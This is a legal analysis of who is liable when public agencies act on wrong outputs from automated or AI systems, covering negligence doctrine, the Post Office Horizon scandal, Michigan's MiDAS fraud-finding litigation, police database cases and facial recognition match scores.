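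The United States federal government can be sued only where it has consented. The Federal Tort Claims Act makes it liable roughly as a private person would be under state law, but excludes claims based on a "discretionary function", even if the official abused the discretion. In *Berkovitz* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an official has no discretion to skip a step that a rule makes compulsory. The step in that case was obtaining safety data before licensing a polio vaccine. Where the official has a choice, the claim is excluded if policy considerations could influence that kind of choice. In *Gaubert* (1991), the court held that such choices can include day-to-day operational decisions.

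An American agency that was free to decide how much to check would therefore have a good argument for immunity, because allocating staff time is a policy decision. The argument would be much weaker if the agency had ignored a binding instruction to check, which gives agencies a reason to keep their instructions vague. For social security benefits, a separate statute also requires disputes to go through the appeal system and bars most other claims for payment.

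### Welfare algorithms and the policy line

Qian (2025), in *Challenging a 'Hurt First, Fix Later' Algorithmic System*, argues that English and Australian courts should impose a duty of care on agencies that use algorithms to look for welfare fraud. Qian treats the choice to use such a tool as a policy decision, but considers processing a person's data and acting on the result to be operational, much like supervising the boys in *Dorset Yacht*.

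Qian extends the duty to the design of the system, using *Dutton v Bognor Regis* (1972). In that case, a council inspector had carelessly approved a house's foundations. Lord Denning reasoned that because the council had extensive control over building work, it had a duty to exercise that control with care. A benefits agency has even more control. The people it investigates cannot see or change the system, and one design error can affect all of them at once.

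These authorities are old, and the House of Lords overruled one of them, *Dutton*, on financial loss in 1990. Courts in both countries have since become more cautious about claims against public bodies. Justice Murphy, who approved the Robodebt settlement, called the alleged duty "novel and untested" and doubted that the claimants could establish it, even though they had limited their case to the scheme's operation. Qian accepts that calling something operational does not by itself create a duty, but thinks the older judges' reasoning about control and vulnerability is still sound.

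The argument works well for failures such as loading the wrong data or ignoring complaints. It is less convincing when the error is built into the policy. Robodebt's projected savings, which Cabinet approved, depended on averaging. The threshold at which a fraud tool flags a claim raises a similar problem. A lower threshold catches more fraud but accuses more innocent people, and courts usually leave that kind of trade-off to governments. But a government should have to show that somebody made the trade-off, and an agency cannot have made it without measuring how many innocent people its tool accused.

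For personal injuries caused by AI agents in the United States, Abungu (2026) would decide whether a duty of care exists by broad category and leave the detailed facts to breach and causation. If public bodies were treated the same way, the dispute would shift from whether an agency owed a duty of care to whether it had checked the AI's advice enough.

### What a careful body would do

Courts deciding whether a defendant breached its duty start with what others in the same position do, but common practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held tug owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tugs carried radios, but Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole trade can be too slow to adopt new equipment. If every benefits office signs its system's demands without reading them, that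 is some evidence that doing so is reasonable, but a court can still find the practice careless.

Courts defer more to professionals. In England a doctor or social worker is generally not negligent if a responsible body of fellow professionals would have acted the same way, provided that the practice withstands logical analysis. Courts also judge conduct by the practice of the time. In *Hill* (2007), the Supreme Court of Canada recognised that police owe suspects a duty of care. Police had placed an Indigenous man's photograph among those of eleven white men, but the court found no breach because officers in 1995 had no settled rules for such line-ups. An official who relies on a new AI tool could benefit from the same reasoning until there is an agreed way to check it.

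The law on contractors is a better guide to when one may rely on somebody else's work. In *Haseldine v Daw* (1941), a lift fell after engineers repaired it badly. The building's owner was not liable, because he had hired a competent firm and could not have judged the repair himself. Four years later, in *Woodward v Hastings*, a pupil slipped on a school step that a cleaner had left icy. The school authority could not avoid liability by delegating the job, because anybody can see whether a step is icy. Parliament later combined the two ideas for building work by requiring occupiers to take reasonable steps to confirm that the contractor is competent and has done the work properly.

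An official relying on an AI output can often check some parts of it but not others. A caseworker cannot inspect the statistical model behind a fraud score, just as the owner could not inspect the lift, but can see whether the score is based on another person's date of birth.

### Expert, instrument or subordinate

If a model resembles an expert, the person relying on it has to choose one competent in the right subject, give it the relevant facts and read the answer critically. English solicitors may normally rely on a specialist barrister's advice but must reject advice that is glaringly wrong. A model has no qualifications, no reputation to lose and none of the insurance that experts usually carry, so the agency needs test results on cases like its own. A good bar exam score is weak evidence of how well a model applies one country's housing rules.

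An instrument calls for different checks. A police officer with a speed gun does not need to understand radar, but somebody must calibrate the device, use it within its range and withdraw it when faults appear. These checks suit rule-based calculations and face-matching software fairly well. They suit a language model less well because the same question can produce different answers and the supplier can change the model from one week to the next, so calibration would have to be continuous.

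A manager gives a new subordinate clear instructions, reads all of their work at first and later reads a sample. This may be the most practical comparison for reviewing AI-written drafts, but it can make reviewers too trusting. A trainee who has been careful with fifty letters will probably be careful with the next, even on an unfamiliar subject, whereas a model's output can be good for fifty routine letters and include a nonexistent rule in the next. A manager can also ask the trainee where a figure came from, but a model's explanation is another output that needs to be verified.

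*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) distinguishes "pure tool use" from planning a task jointly with an AI agent. Ordinary rules on defective products and warnings would still govern tool use, while for joint planning Yao draws on the law about people who act together. This distinction makes sense for officials too. An official who lets an agent decide which records to search has delegated part of the inquiry, and checking the final answer will not reveal what the agent didn't look for.

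### Errors that users cannot foresee

Negligence law asks people to guard against harm they could have foreseen. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, argues that AI undermines this standard for its users. Agencies and companies buy decision tools to find patterns that humans miss, so a user who disagrees with a tool cannot easily tell whether it has made a mistake or detected a pattern the user missed. Reviewers also have limited attention, software brings security flaws into decisions that previously had none, and errors may fall unevenly on different groups. Selbst expects AI to reduce injuries overall but leave the people it does injure with nobody to sue, because errors become a statistical certainty rather than the user's fault.

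Selbst does not want to excuse users by treating AI as an independent actor, because professionals could then shed their responsibilities by "buying a fancier computer". But Selbst doubts that courts can adapt to AI as they did to earlier technologies, partly because of corporate secrecy and the speed of change. Selbst thinks legislation may have to require systems that people can interpret.

Whether an error is foreseeable depends on how precisely someone has to foresee it. Nobody could have predicted that a particular score would be wrong, but an agency can foresee that some scores will be. Abungu makes a related argument in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, that a novel or obscure path to the harm should not excuse AI developers. Selbst's argument is harder to answer on precautions. Knowing that 2% of scores are wrong does not help a caseworker find the wrong ones, and nobody is negligent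 for failing to take a precaution that would not have worked. The argument is therefore strong for statistical scores but weak for an invented legal citation or a debt that the payslips on file contradict, because a caseworker can find those mistakes without understanding the system.

### When ignoring the output is careless

The tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper* were at fault for not using a device that would have helped. The same reasoning could apply to officials who refuse to use AI, or who override it. Suppose caseworkers deciding alone get 80 cases in 1,000 wrong, and a system gets 30 wrong. An office that continues to rely on caseworkers alone makes about 50 more errors per 1,000 cases. If the system is cheap and the comparison is sound, someone harmed by one of those errors has a reasonable argument that the office should have used it.

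The argument for a duty to use the better system is stronger against an agency than against an individual official. An agency can compare error rates over thousands of cases, whereas an official may have information about a particular case that the system lacks. If that information is a payslip, the system's average accuracy does not justify ignoring it. A duty to use the system would also not remove the duty to check it, just as a captain with a radio should still look at the sky, because the forecast and the captain's own observations can be wrong for different reasons.

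### What a check would have changed

A claimant who proves carelessness must still show that a proper check would have prevented the harm. This is easy if the caseworker left an accurate payslip unread, but checking would have made no difference if every record contained the employer's mistake. In the British Columbia tax case, the judge found that the officials had owed the taxpayer a duty and breached it, but he lost because the breach had not caused the losses he claimed.

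The standard of proof can produce strange results. Suppose 100 people are harmed by wrong scores that nobody reviewed, and careful reviewers catch 30% of wrong scores. A review would have spared about 30 of these people, but if nothing distinguishes their cases, each has only a 30% chance of being among them, so all 100 lose. If reviewers caught 60%, all 100 could win, including about 40 whom a review would not have helped. Courts prefer specific evidence to bare percentages, which is another reason the contents of the file matter so much. The standard of proof also means that the worse humans are at reviewing an output, the safer an agency may be from liability for not reviewing it. A claimant might then do better to argue that the agency should never have used the system.

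A person can usually recover money paid towards an unlawful debt without proving negligence, so the negligence claim matters mainly for the harm that followed, such as bank charges, eviction or illness. English law does not compensate distress alone; the claimant must have a recognised psychiatric illness. Canada's Supreme Court dropped the requirement for a diagnosis in 2017, but the mental injury must still be serious and prolonged.

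Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* proposes extending the duty of care to economic and emotional injury where a general-purpose AI model behaves much like a human committing a serious wrong. This might help someone harmed by a fraud allegation that such a model made up, but probably not someone harmed by a simple program that averaged their income.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

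All of this assumes that the claimant can prove the output was wrong, which can be hard, as cases brought by Britain's state-owned Post Office showed. From 1999 the Post Office used Fujitsu's Horizon software for its branch accounts. Horizon reported shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office tried to recover the money from the sub-postmasters who ran the branches. Dillon, in *Government considers ending 'computer is right' rule following Horizon scandal*, counts over 900 wrongful prosecutions. The Post Office also brought civil claims, including one against Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Yorkshire, over a supposed shortfall of about £26,000. He defended himself in court and lost in 2007. The judge ordered him to pay £321,000 in costs, which bankrupted him.

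English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that the computer was working properly. Christie (2023) traces the section's repeal to a 1997 recommendation by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales. Courts then relied on an older presumption about mechanical instruments, which they took to include computers, as Green (2023) explains in *Computer says guilty*.

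Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* describes the threshold for displacing the presumption as low, and once a defendant meets it, the prosecution has to prove to the criminal standard that the source was reliable. But the evidence of faults is usually inside the system, and Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that a person without access is unlikely to obtain it. Sub-postmasters could see that their accounts did not balance, but Fujitsu held the error logs that might have explained why. In December 2019, after 555 of them had sued together, a High Court judge found that Horizon had bugs that could cause false shortfalls. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, most of which went on the claimants' legal costs and funding.

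The presumption lets a court assume that a machine was working when there is no evidence of a fault. As Green notes, trials would be unmanageable without presumptions, and few people want an expert to prove that every phone bill and till receipt came from a working machine. But the presumption does not make it reasonable for an organisation to assume that its own system is working when it is receiving complaints. Many branches reported unexplained shortfalls, which gave the Post Office a reason to investigate Horizon, whatever a court would have presumed.

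Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on the presumption in January 2025. Parallel Parliament records that Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed in February 2026 to bring back section 69. Her revised amendment in March would have abolished the presumption but still allowed computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), she withdrew it after the minister offered to change the rules of criminal procedure instead. Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the sub-postmasters, told the House that France, Germany and India demand more proof of reliability and their criminal courts still function. He also asked the minister to deal with civil cases.

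In May the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved a draft for consultation with the peers. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record its concern about the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked. The draft was meant to improve compliance with existing law, under which a prosecutor must prove that information a person entered into a computer was accurate. That requirement addresses bad inputs, but Horizon's central problem was the software, and the same legislation expressly preserves the presumption about mechanical devices. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, which the committee made in June, left the relevant part of the rules unchanged.

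The Post Office is opposing an appeal over Capture, the accounting program that preceded Horizon. Parallel Parliament quotes Lord Beamish, another campaigner, as saying that Capture was wrong too and ran from floppy disks that could be corrupted. AI will make such disputes harder. Engineers with access to the code could trace a Horizon shortfall to a particular bug, but a machine-learning model may produce a wrong score while working as its designers intended. Proof that the computer was "operating correctly" would then be very weak evidence that its answer was right.

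### Who pays

Under vicarious liability, an employer normally pays for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was not at fault. In Britain the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 applies this rule to central government. A claimant harmed by a careless caseworker can therefore seek damages from the department, which can afford to pay them.

Vicarious liability depends on an individual having committed a civil wrong. A software system cannot commit one, because the law does not treat it as a person. If the caseworker reasonably trusted the system, the claimant has to show that the agency itself was careless. Treating the system as the agency's subordinate in law would make the agency automatically liable for the system's mistakes. Courts have not gone that far, but they have been unreceptive to the argument that the software, rather than the organisation using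 it, is responsible. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about refunds, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and held that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

An older Australian rule can make it harder for claimants to sue the state. In *Enever v The King* (1906), the High Court held that the state was not liable for a constable's wrongful arrest, because the law gave the decision to the constable personally. Several states have abolished the rule by statute. Where it survives, an agency could benefit from naming a human as the decision-maker, even if that human only signs what the AI system produces.

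Under American federal law, by contrast, someone injured by a federal employee's negligence on the job must sue the government instead of the employee. If the discretionary function exception protects the government, the claimant still cannot sue the employee and gets nothing.

An agency that pays compensation may want to recover the money from the supplier. Tschider, a law professor at Loyola University Chicago, finds that AI contracts often limit the supplier's liability, which makes victims less likely to recover compensation. A public body that accepts such a term takes on the cost of errors it may be unable to detect.

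### Clauses that protect good faith

Many statutes protect officials who act in good faith, but the extent of the protection depends on the wording. The Police Act 1990 in New South Wales protects an officer from liability for harm caused "in the exercise by the member in good faith of a function". Whether this covers an honest but careless officer depends on whether good faith means only honesty. England's Mental Health Act 1983 protects people who detain or treat patients unless they acted "in bad faith or without reasonable care", so it does not protect a careless official.

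Suppose a caseworker covered by a clause like the Australian one signs a demand for £1,900 without opening the payslips, honestly believing that the system is always right. If good faith means only honesty, the clause protects the caseworker, however unthinking the belief. Some courts have required more than honesty. In *Mid Density Developments v Rockdale* (1993), an Australian council gave out wrong information about flood risk without consulting the flood studies it held. The Federal Court held that good faith in that statute required "more than honest ineptitude", and that the council had to make a real attempt to answer from the material it had. In *Finney* (2004), Canada's Supreme Court refused good-faith protection to Quebec's bar association, which had failed for over a year to act effectively against a dangerous lawyer. The association's carelessness was too serious to count as good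 faith, even though nobody had shown that it meant harm.

On the *Mid Density* reading, the caseworker who didn't read the payslips could well lose the protection, because the payslips were in the file and nobody tried to use them. A caseworker who opened the file and misread a payslip would probably keep it. But the case concerned one statute about giving information, and a court could read a different clause more generously. A caseworker whose office gave no access to the payslips is in a stronger position under either reading, and the claimant would do better to sue the agency that designed the job that way. Suing the agency is easier in New South Wales than elsewhere, because a separate statute requires courts to disregard an employee's personal immunity when deciding whether the employer is vicariously liable.

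## Qualified immunity and good faith: Michigan's automated fraud findings

Under a good-faith clause, a court usually asks what the official honestly believed. In the United States, someone who seeks damages from a state official for violating the federal Constitution must instead overcome qualified immunity, which has almost nothing to do with the official's honesty. This rule was tested after Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system that averaged wages, much as Robodebt did, and then accused people of fraud.

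### The test since *Harlow*

Claimants rely on section 1983, a federal statute that makes a "person" who violates constitutional rights under state authority liable for damages. To overcome qualified immunity, they must show that the official violated a constitutional right and that the right was clearly established at the time, so that any reasonable official would have known the conduct was unlawful. Judges may consider these requirements in either order, and a judge who finds that the right was not clearly established can stop without deciding whether the official violated it.

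Before 1982, an official could also lose immunity solely for acting maliciously. The Supreme Court dropped this part of the test in *Harlow v. Fitzgerald* (1982), in which an Air Force analyst who had exposed cost overruns sued two of President Nixon's aides over the loss of his job. The Court reasoned that almost anyone can allege malice and a judge can rarely rule it out without hearing witnesses, so officials would face long and costly questioning even over weak claims. A judge can usually decide whether the law was clear on a given date by reading earlier cases.

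Under *Harlow*, immunity depends on whether the law was clear, so an official who never considered the law can still be liable, and one who privately believed that a system was illegal may still be immune. This is nearly the reverse of misfeasance in public office, where the Robodebt inquiries spent years examining what officials believed. The facts an official knew still matter, though. A memo warning that a system counts wages twice can make it unreasonable to act on its output, but an email in which the official doubts that the system is legal adds little.

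### Old rights and new tools

A claimant normally needs an earlier decision on similar facts to show that a right was clearly established. This favours officials who use new technology, because the first agency to let software decide who committed fraud has had no warning from earlier cases. If the court grants immunity without deciding whether the practice was constitutional, the next agency has no warning either.

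The counter-argument is that officials who use a new tool may still violate a long-established right. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it stops someone's welfare payments, and its reasoning did not depend on who or what had decided to stop them. In *Hope v. Pelzer* (2002), a case about guards who handcuffed a prisoner to a post in the sun for seven hours, the court also accepted that officials can have fair warning that their conduct is unlawful even in novel circumstances. But in later decisions the court has required precedent to have put the question "beyond debate".

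Much therefore depends on how broadly a court describes the right. The rule that the state must give notice before taking property is old and clear, but an official can't tell from it whether an email to a disused account is enough. An official would know exactly what to avoid under a rule that software may not infer fraud from an unreturned form, but no court had stated that rule when Michigan switched its system on. The counter-argument is convincing when software cuts off benefits without a hearing, since *Goldberg* already forbade that. It is weaker when the agency provided some notice or check and the complaint is that it was inadequate.

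### How MiDAS found fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. It cost $52 million, according to Bridge Michigan (2024). The software company FAST Enterprises built it, and the consultancy CSG helped write the specification and managed the project. Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in his *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*. The system ran on logic trees, which are fixed rules that lead from each answer to the next step.

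A case usually began when a former employer objected to a claim, or when MiDAS, the automated system, found a mismatch between someone's benefits and their wages. MiDAS spread a quarter's wages evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks. Judge Alice Batchelder gave an example in her dissent in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a federal appeal in the Sixth Circuit about the system. A woman is on benefits in January and earns $1,300 from a new job in March. MiDAS counts those wages as $100 a week for the whole quarter, including the weeks when she was on benefits.

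Michigan's system made findings of dishonesty as well as debt, while Robodebt made findings only of debt. A finding of dishonesty requires evidence of what the person intended, and MiDAS used a questionnaire to gather it. The first question was whether the person had intentionally given false information, but the system ignored the answer "no". The second was why they believed they were entitled to benefits, and none of the eight possible answers was that they met the conditions. The system recorded fraud if the person chose "I needed the money" or did not reply within ten days (14 for people who used the post). Choosing "I did not understand how to report my earnings" led to a finding of honest mistake. Only "Other" took the case out of the automatic process. Federal investigators later found that most of the automatic fraud findings were made because people had not replied.

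The agency followed CSG's recommendation to spread wages when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied good figures, but it rejected CSG's advice to make clear on the form that the inquiry was about fraud. CSG had also suggested that an examiner review each decision the system recommended. Even under that plan, an examiner would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the system, so agreeing would have been less work.

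The penalty was up to four times the overpayment, plus interest of 1% a month. The agency demanded that Patti Jo Cahoo, for whom the federal case is named, repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. It kept penalties and interest in a separate fund, which grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to MIRS's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017).

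### What reached the accused

The questionnaire mentioned a "question of eligibility" but did not explain what the person had supposedly done. Many people never saw it. MiDAS searched six years of records, so it accused people who had stopped claiming benefits long before. It posted messages to online accounts they no longer opened and sent letters to addresses they had left. Thousands of letters came back undelivered, and nobody followed up.

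After a fraud finding, MiDAS sent three letters in separate envelopes, two of them with the same title. People had 30 days to protest before the finding became final. The letters gave a telephone number for questions, but state auditors found that the agency had left more than 90% of calls to that number unanswered. If someone did not pay, MiDAS arranged to take their tax refunds, and the agency could then take part of their wages.

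Cahoo admitted deleting some of the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming benefits. She learned how much she owed from a credit report while preparing for bankruptcy. Kristen Mendyk had moved house, and the agency took almost $6,000 from her. An agency witness believed that an examiner had decided Mendyk's case, but the computer log marked the decisions "batch", the label for an automatic step, and showed several stages passing within seconds between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. Mendyk admitted mistakenly reporting the wrong wages. She could still challenge the procedure, because people who owe money are also entitled to a hearing.

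### How often the findings were wrong

The best-known figure for MiDAS is a 93% error rate. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported it from a partial review of 53,633 flagged cases. The state had looked at 22,427 of them, according to the Associated Press (2017). Many later accounts credit the figure to Michigan's Auditor General. Lawson noted in the *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan) that the claimants' lawyers had taken the figure from news articles and conceded that the state had never produced such an audit report.

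*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) is a later, fuller review and the better source. In it, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported on 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The MiDAS computer system alone had decided 40,195 of them, and the agency reversed 85% of those. An investigator had taken part in the other 22,589, of which the agency reversed 44%. Adding the 4,955 appealed cases brings the total involving MiDAS to about 67,700 fraud findings in less than two years.

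Most of those who won a reversal had been overpaid but had not meant to deceive anyone, so these percentages do not mean that 85% of the people owed nothing. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives reasons for the reversals in about half of the cases with staff involvement. Wage spreading accounted for 72% of them, and the agency reversed those findings unless the employer could supply weekly figures. A reversal therefore often meant that the agency could not prove fraud. This is the right measure for judging the agency, since it should have had proof before making the accusation.

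Cases in which an investigator took part were reversed about half as often as cases without one, but the comparison is rough because the agency may have sent investigators different cases. A reversal rate of 44% is also very high for work that a person had supposedly examined. Staff could decide cases using the same logic trees as the computer, and when they did, they had no more evidence of intent than the computer had.

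### The case against the officials

Cahoo and others sued three contractors and 19 agency employees in federal court in March 2017. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan and three other states, denied the officials immunity on the main claim, which alleged that the agency had ended the claimants' benefits and seized their money without first giving them a chance to be heard. The court held that *Goldberg* and similar cases had clearly established this right, and that using a computer made no difference. But it granted the officials immunity on a Fourth Amendment claim of unreasonable seizure, because no case had clearly applied the amendment in this context.

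At that stage the court had to assume the allegations were true, but the evidence then weakened the case. Lawson refused to let the claimants represent everyone accused, because people had received different notices and some had seen them. The remaining claimants also had to connect each official to a particular wrong, since section 1983 does not make managers liable simply for being in charge. Clayton Tierney, who had led the MiDAS project, was already out of the case because the complaint contained nothing specific about him beyond his job.

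Sharon Moffett-Massey became director six months after the launch. She turned off the automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff reported that the system was finding fraud for odd reasons, such as late filing. Lawson therefore dismissed the complaint against her about automatic decisions. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the policy unit, had recommended against the fraud logic trees, and Lawson thought it wrong to blame him for something he had opposed. The remaining issue was their part in approving the forms, which carried Moffett-Massey's name under the words "authorized by". In 2021 Lawson refused both of them immunity and left a jury to decide whether they were responsible.

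The Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling by two votes to one in June 2023. The four remaining claimants had all stopped receiving benefits before the agency accused them. The agency took their money months or years later, after sending notices and allowing 30 days to appeal. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton reasoned that *Goldberg* did not cover this situation, and that no other case clearly showed these forms to be inadequate when people could appeal before losing anything. Sutton agreed that it made no sense to let a computer decide whether someone had intended fraud. But he wrote that "technology has nothing to do with it", since he would have reached the same result if staff had carried out every step.

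Batchelder thought the harm occurred when the agency declared someone guilty, barred them from benefits and set the penalty. The only notice before that point was the questionnaire, and she would have let a jury decide whether it was adequate. Her view seems closer to what the claimants experienced, because a right of appeal is little use to someone who has not heard of the accusation. The majority answered that nobody had produced evidence linking Moffett-Massey or Geskey to how the notices were delivered. That may be correct, but it left no official accountable for the undelivered notices, which had probably done the most damage.

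The court did not decide whether the forms violated the Constitution, so officials who use similar forms in future could raise much the same defence. But it stood by its 2019 ruling, and officials in its jurisdiction who let software cut off current benefits without a hearing cannot defend themselves by arguing that the software is new.

### The contractors and the state

Lawson treated FAST, a private contractor, as ineligible for qualified immunity but able to argue that it had relied in good faith on existing law. FAST said it had followed the agency's instructions and that no law at the time prohibited automatic decisions. Lawson rejected this defence, partly because a Michigan statute already required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims, and a computer program is not a representative. He also found enough evidence for a jury to decide whether FAST and CSG had helped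 to cause the harm.

The four claimants dropped the case in January 2024, before a jury had decided it (Muyskens, 2024, *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*). The contractors paid $180,000 in total, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*, and both maintained that they would have won at trial.

Claimants had more success in a separate case against the agency itself. A state is not a "person" under section 1983, so Grant Bauserman sued in Michigan's courts under the state constitution. The agency had demanded $19,910 from him in December 2014. He protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June, before properly considering his evidence. It then decided that he had been entitled to his benefits and returned the money.

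The agency argued that it could not owe damages because other remedies existed. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven justices disagreed. They held that the state can owe damages for violating its constitution unless the constitution gives enforcement of the right to another branch of government, or another branch has already provided an adequate remedy. They also held that the state is liable for its employees' violations even if the employees were not following a policy. Bauserman therefore did not have to identify the official who had approved a form, or cite an earlier case about a similar computer system. Two of the three dissenting justices argued that only the legislature should create such claims.

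In October 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. About 3,200 people shared the money, and their lawyer told Bridge Michigan that all of them would recover more than they had lost. But they were only about 6% of the almost 50,000 people affected by the fraud findings in the agency's review. One reason is probably that the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that claimants had to act within six months of first losing property. One of the original three claimants missed that deadline. The judge who approved the settlement congratulated the lawyers on the result for those they could represent "given the limitations" set by the state Supreme Court, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024).

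Many others had to rely on the agency's own review, which led to refunds of $20.8 million. The state had promised to conduct that review and suspend collection when it settled an earlier lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*. No court awarded damages against any official in *Cahoo*. Moffett-Massey lost her post as director in January 2017 and moved to "special projects". The state paid for nearly everything because Michigan's judges had allowed a claim that did not depend on one person's fault.

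### Wrong police records: *Evans* and *Herring*

American criminal courts use "good faith" in a different sense. They often exclude evidence that police found through an unconstitutional search or arrest. Under the good-faith exception, prosecutors may still use that evidence if the police reasonably relied on something that turned out to be wrong, such as a defective warrant. Two of the leading cases concern incorrect database records.

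In *Arizona v. Evans* (1995), Phoenix police stopped Isaac Evans for driving the wrong way down a one-way street. The patrol car's computer showed a warrant for his arrest, so the officers arrested him, and they found marijuana in the car. A court had cancelled the warrant 17 days earlier. The Supreme Court assumed that court staff had failed to tell the police, and it allowed the evidence. It reasoned that courts exclude evidence to deter police misconduct, and that excluding it here would do little to make court clerks more careful. A clerk had testified that such errors happened once every three or four years. Justice O'Connor agreed with the result but warned that police could not reasonably rely on a record system that had no way to ensure its accuracy and regularly led to false arrests.

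*Herring v. United States* (2009) concerned a mistake by the police themselves. Bennie Dean Herring went to a sheriff's office in Alabama to collect something from his impounded truck. An investigator who knew him asked a clerk to check for warrants, and the clerk telephoned a neighbouring county, whose computer showed one. The clerk there looked for the paper copy but could not find it, because a court had recalled the warrant five months earlier. She called back within about 15 minutes, but the investigator had already arrested Herring and found drugs and a gun.

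Checking the paper copy revealed the error, but the investigator had not waited for that check. Five of the nine justices still allowed the evidence. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that courts should exclude evidence to deter deliberate, reckless or grossly negligent conduct, or in some circumstances "recurring or systemic negligence". One clerk's isolated mistake, not directly connected to the arrest, did not meet that standard. Relying on the warrant system might have been reckless if Herring had shown that it was full of errors. But the investigator had never had reason to doubt the other county's records, and neither clerk could remember a similar mix-up.

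Justice Ginsburg, in dissent, asked how a defendant without money could prove that a police database has systemic errors, and this is a serious weakness in the majority's approach. Two clerks' memories are poor evidence of an error rate, because people notice a stale record only when it causes a problem that somebody traces. A police force also has a reason not to audit its database, since an audit may show that the errors are systemic and without one the force can call every mistake isolated. Roberts's reasoning weakens this incentive somewhat, since he would also exclude evidence if police had been reckless in maintaining the system.

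### Agencies that know their system errs

*Evans* and *Herring* give a police force that knows about repeated errors a reason to correct them or to check each record before acting on it. Once an audit or a run of false arrests exposes the problem, the force can no longer present the next false arrest as bad luck. Neither case fixes a rate at which errors become systemic, but by any ordinary standard a system like MiDAS would far exceed it, while one stale warrant every few years would fall below it. Most real systems probably fall in between, where the burden of checking also matters. In *Herring*, a check would have taken a quarter of an hour.

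These rulings decide whether prosecutors can use evidence, not who receives damages. A judge deciding whether to exclude evidence weighs deterring police misconduct against the risk of freeing a guilty person, while a judge in a damages claim decides who bears a loss that has already happened. In *Herring*, the justices accepted that the arrest had violated the Constitution and still let the prosecution use the evidence, so admitting evidence does not make an arrest lawful. Excluding evidence also does not help an innocent person on whom the police found nothing, or someone like Bauserman, who never faced a criminal trial.

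The two areas of law overlap. When police act on a warrant, the Supreme Court applies the same standard of objective reasonableness to qualified immunity and the good-faith exception. Ginsburg noted that the investigator in *Herring* would probably have been immune from a damages claim, and an officer sued over a wrong face match can invoke the same immunity.

Unlike officers, cities and counties have no qualified immunity under section 1983, but a claimant must show that the local government's own policy or custom caused the violation, or that it was deliberately indifferent to the risk. Proof that managers knew of repeated false arrests and changed nothing is good evidence of that indifference. A state agency with the same knowledge is not liable for damages under section 1983, so whether it has to pay depends largely on whether its state's law allows a claim like Bauserman's.

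## Arrests based on a facial recognition match

Police in the United States have arrested innocent people because software found that their faces resembled a face on camera. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counts over a dozen such arrests in recent years. That figure includes only the cases that became public, and the error rate can't be calculated from it without knowing how many searches police ran. In the lawsuits that followed, much has depended on what the police did between receiving the match and making the arrest.

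### What a match score measures

Facial recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers. To identify someone, police submit an image, often a frame from a security camera, and the software compares its numbers with those of every photograph in a database. It scores each photograph for similarity and returns the highest-scoring ones in order. Police can also set a threshold, which is the minimum score a photograph needs to be returned. Techdirt's *How AI Can Lead To False Arrests & Wrongful Convictions* (2026) notes that a lower threshold produces more alerts but also more mistaken identifications. It compares this to tests for infection, which are often set to give more false alarms in order to miss fewer infectious people. That works in medicine because a professional then looks into each case.

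Robert Dillon, the man in the CBS report, was reportedly a "93% match" for a suspect in Jacksonville Beach. The score measures how alike two images are, on a scale chosen by the supplier. It does not mean there was a 93% chance that Dillon was the suspect. That chance also depends on how many other people in the database look as much like the suspect, and on whether the suspect is in the database at all.

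Suppose the database holds one million faces, and the software wrongly matches an innocent person to the image once in every 100,000 comparisons. (This rate is illustrative, and real rates vary with the software, the threshold and the quality of the image.) One search will then return about 10 innocent people. If the culprit is also in the database and the software finds them, the list has eleven names. Every person on it could have a similarity score above 90%, but on average each has only a 1 in 11 chance (about 9%) of being the culprit. If there is only a 50% chance that the culprit is in the database, that figure drops below 5%.

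The ranking helps a little. When the culprit is in the database, their photograph will usually score near the top, so the first candidate is more likely to be the culprit than the tenth. But when the culprit is not in the database, an innocent person comes first and the list looks much the same. A bigger database is more likely to include the culprit, but it also includes more lookalikes. With ten million faces and the same error rate, the search would return about a hundred innocent people.

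Even a correct match identifies only the person in the picture, and the police still have to connect that person to the crime.

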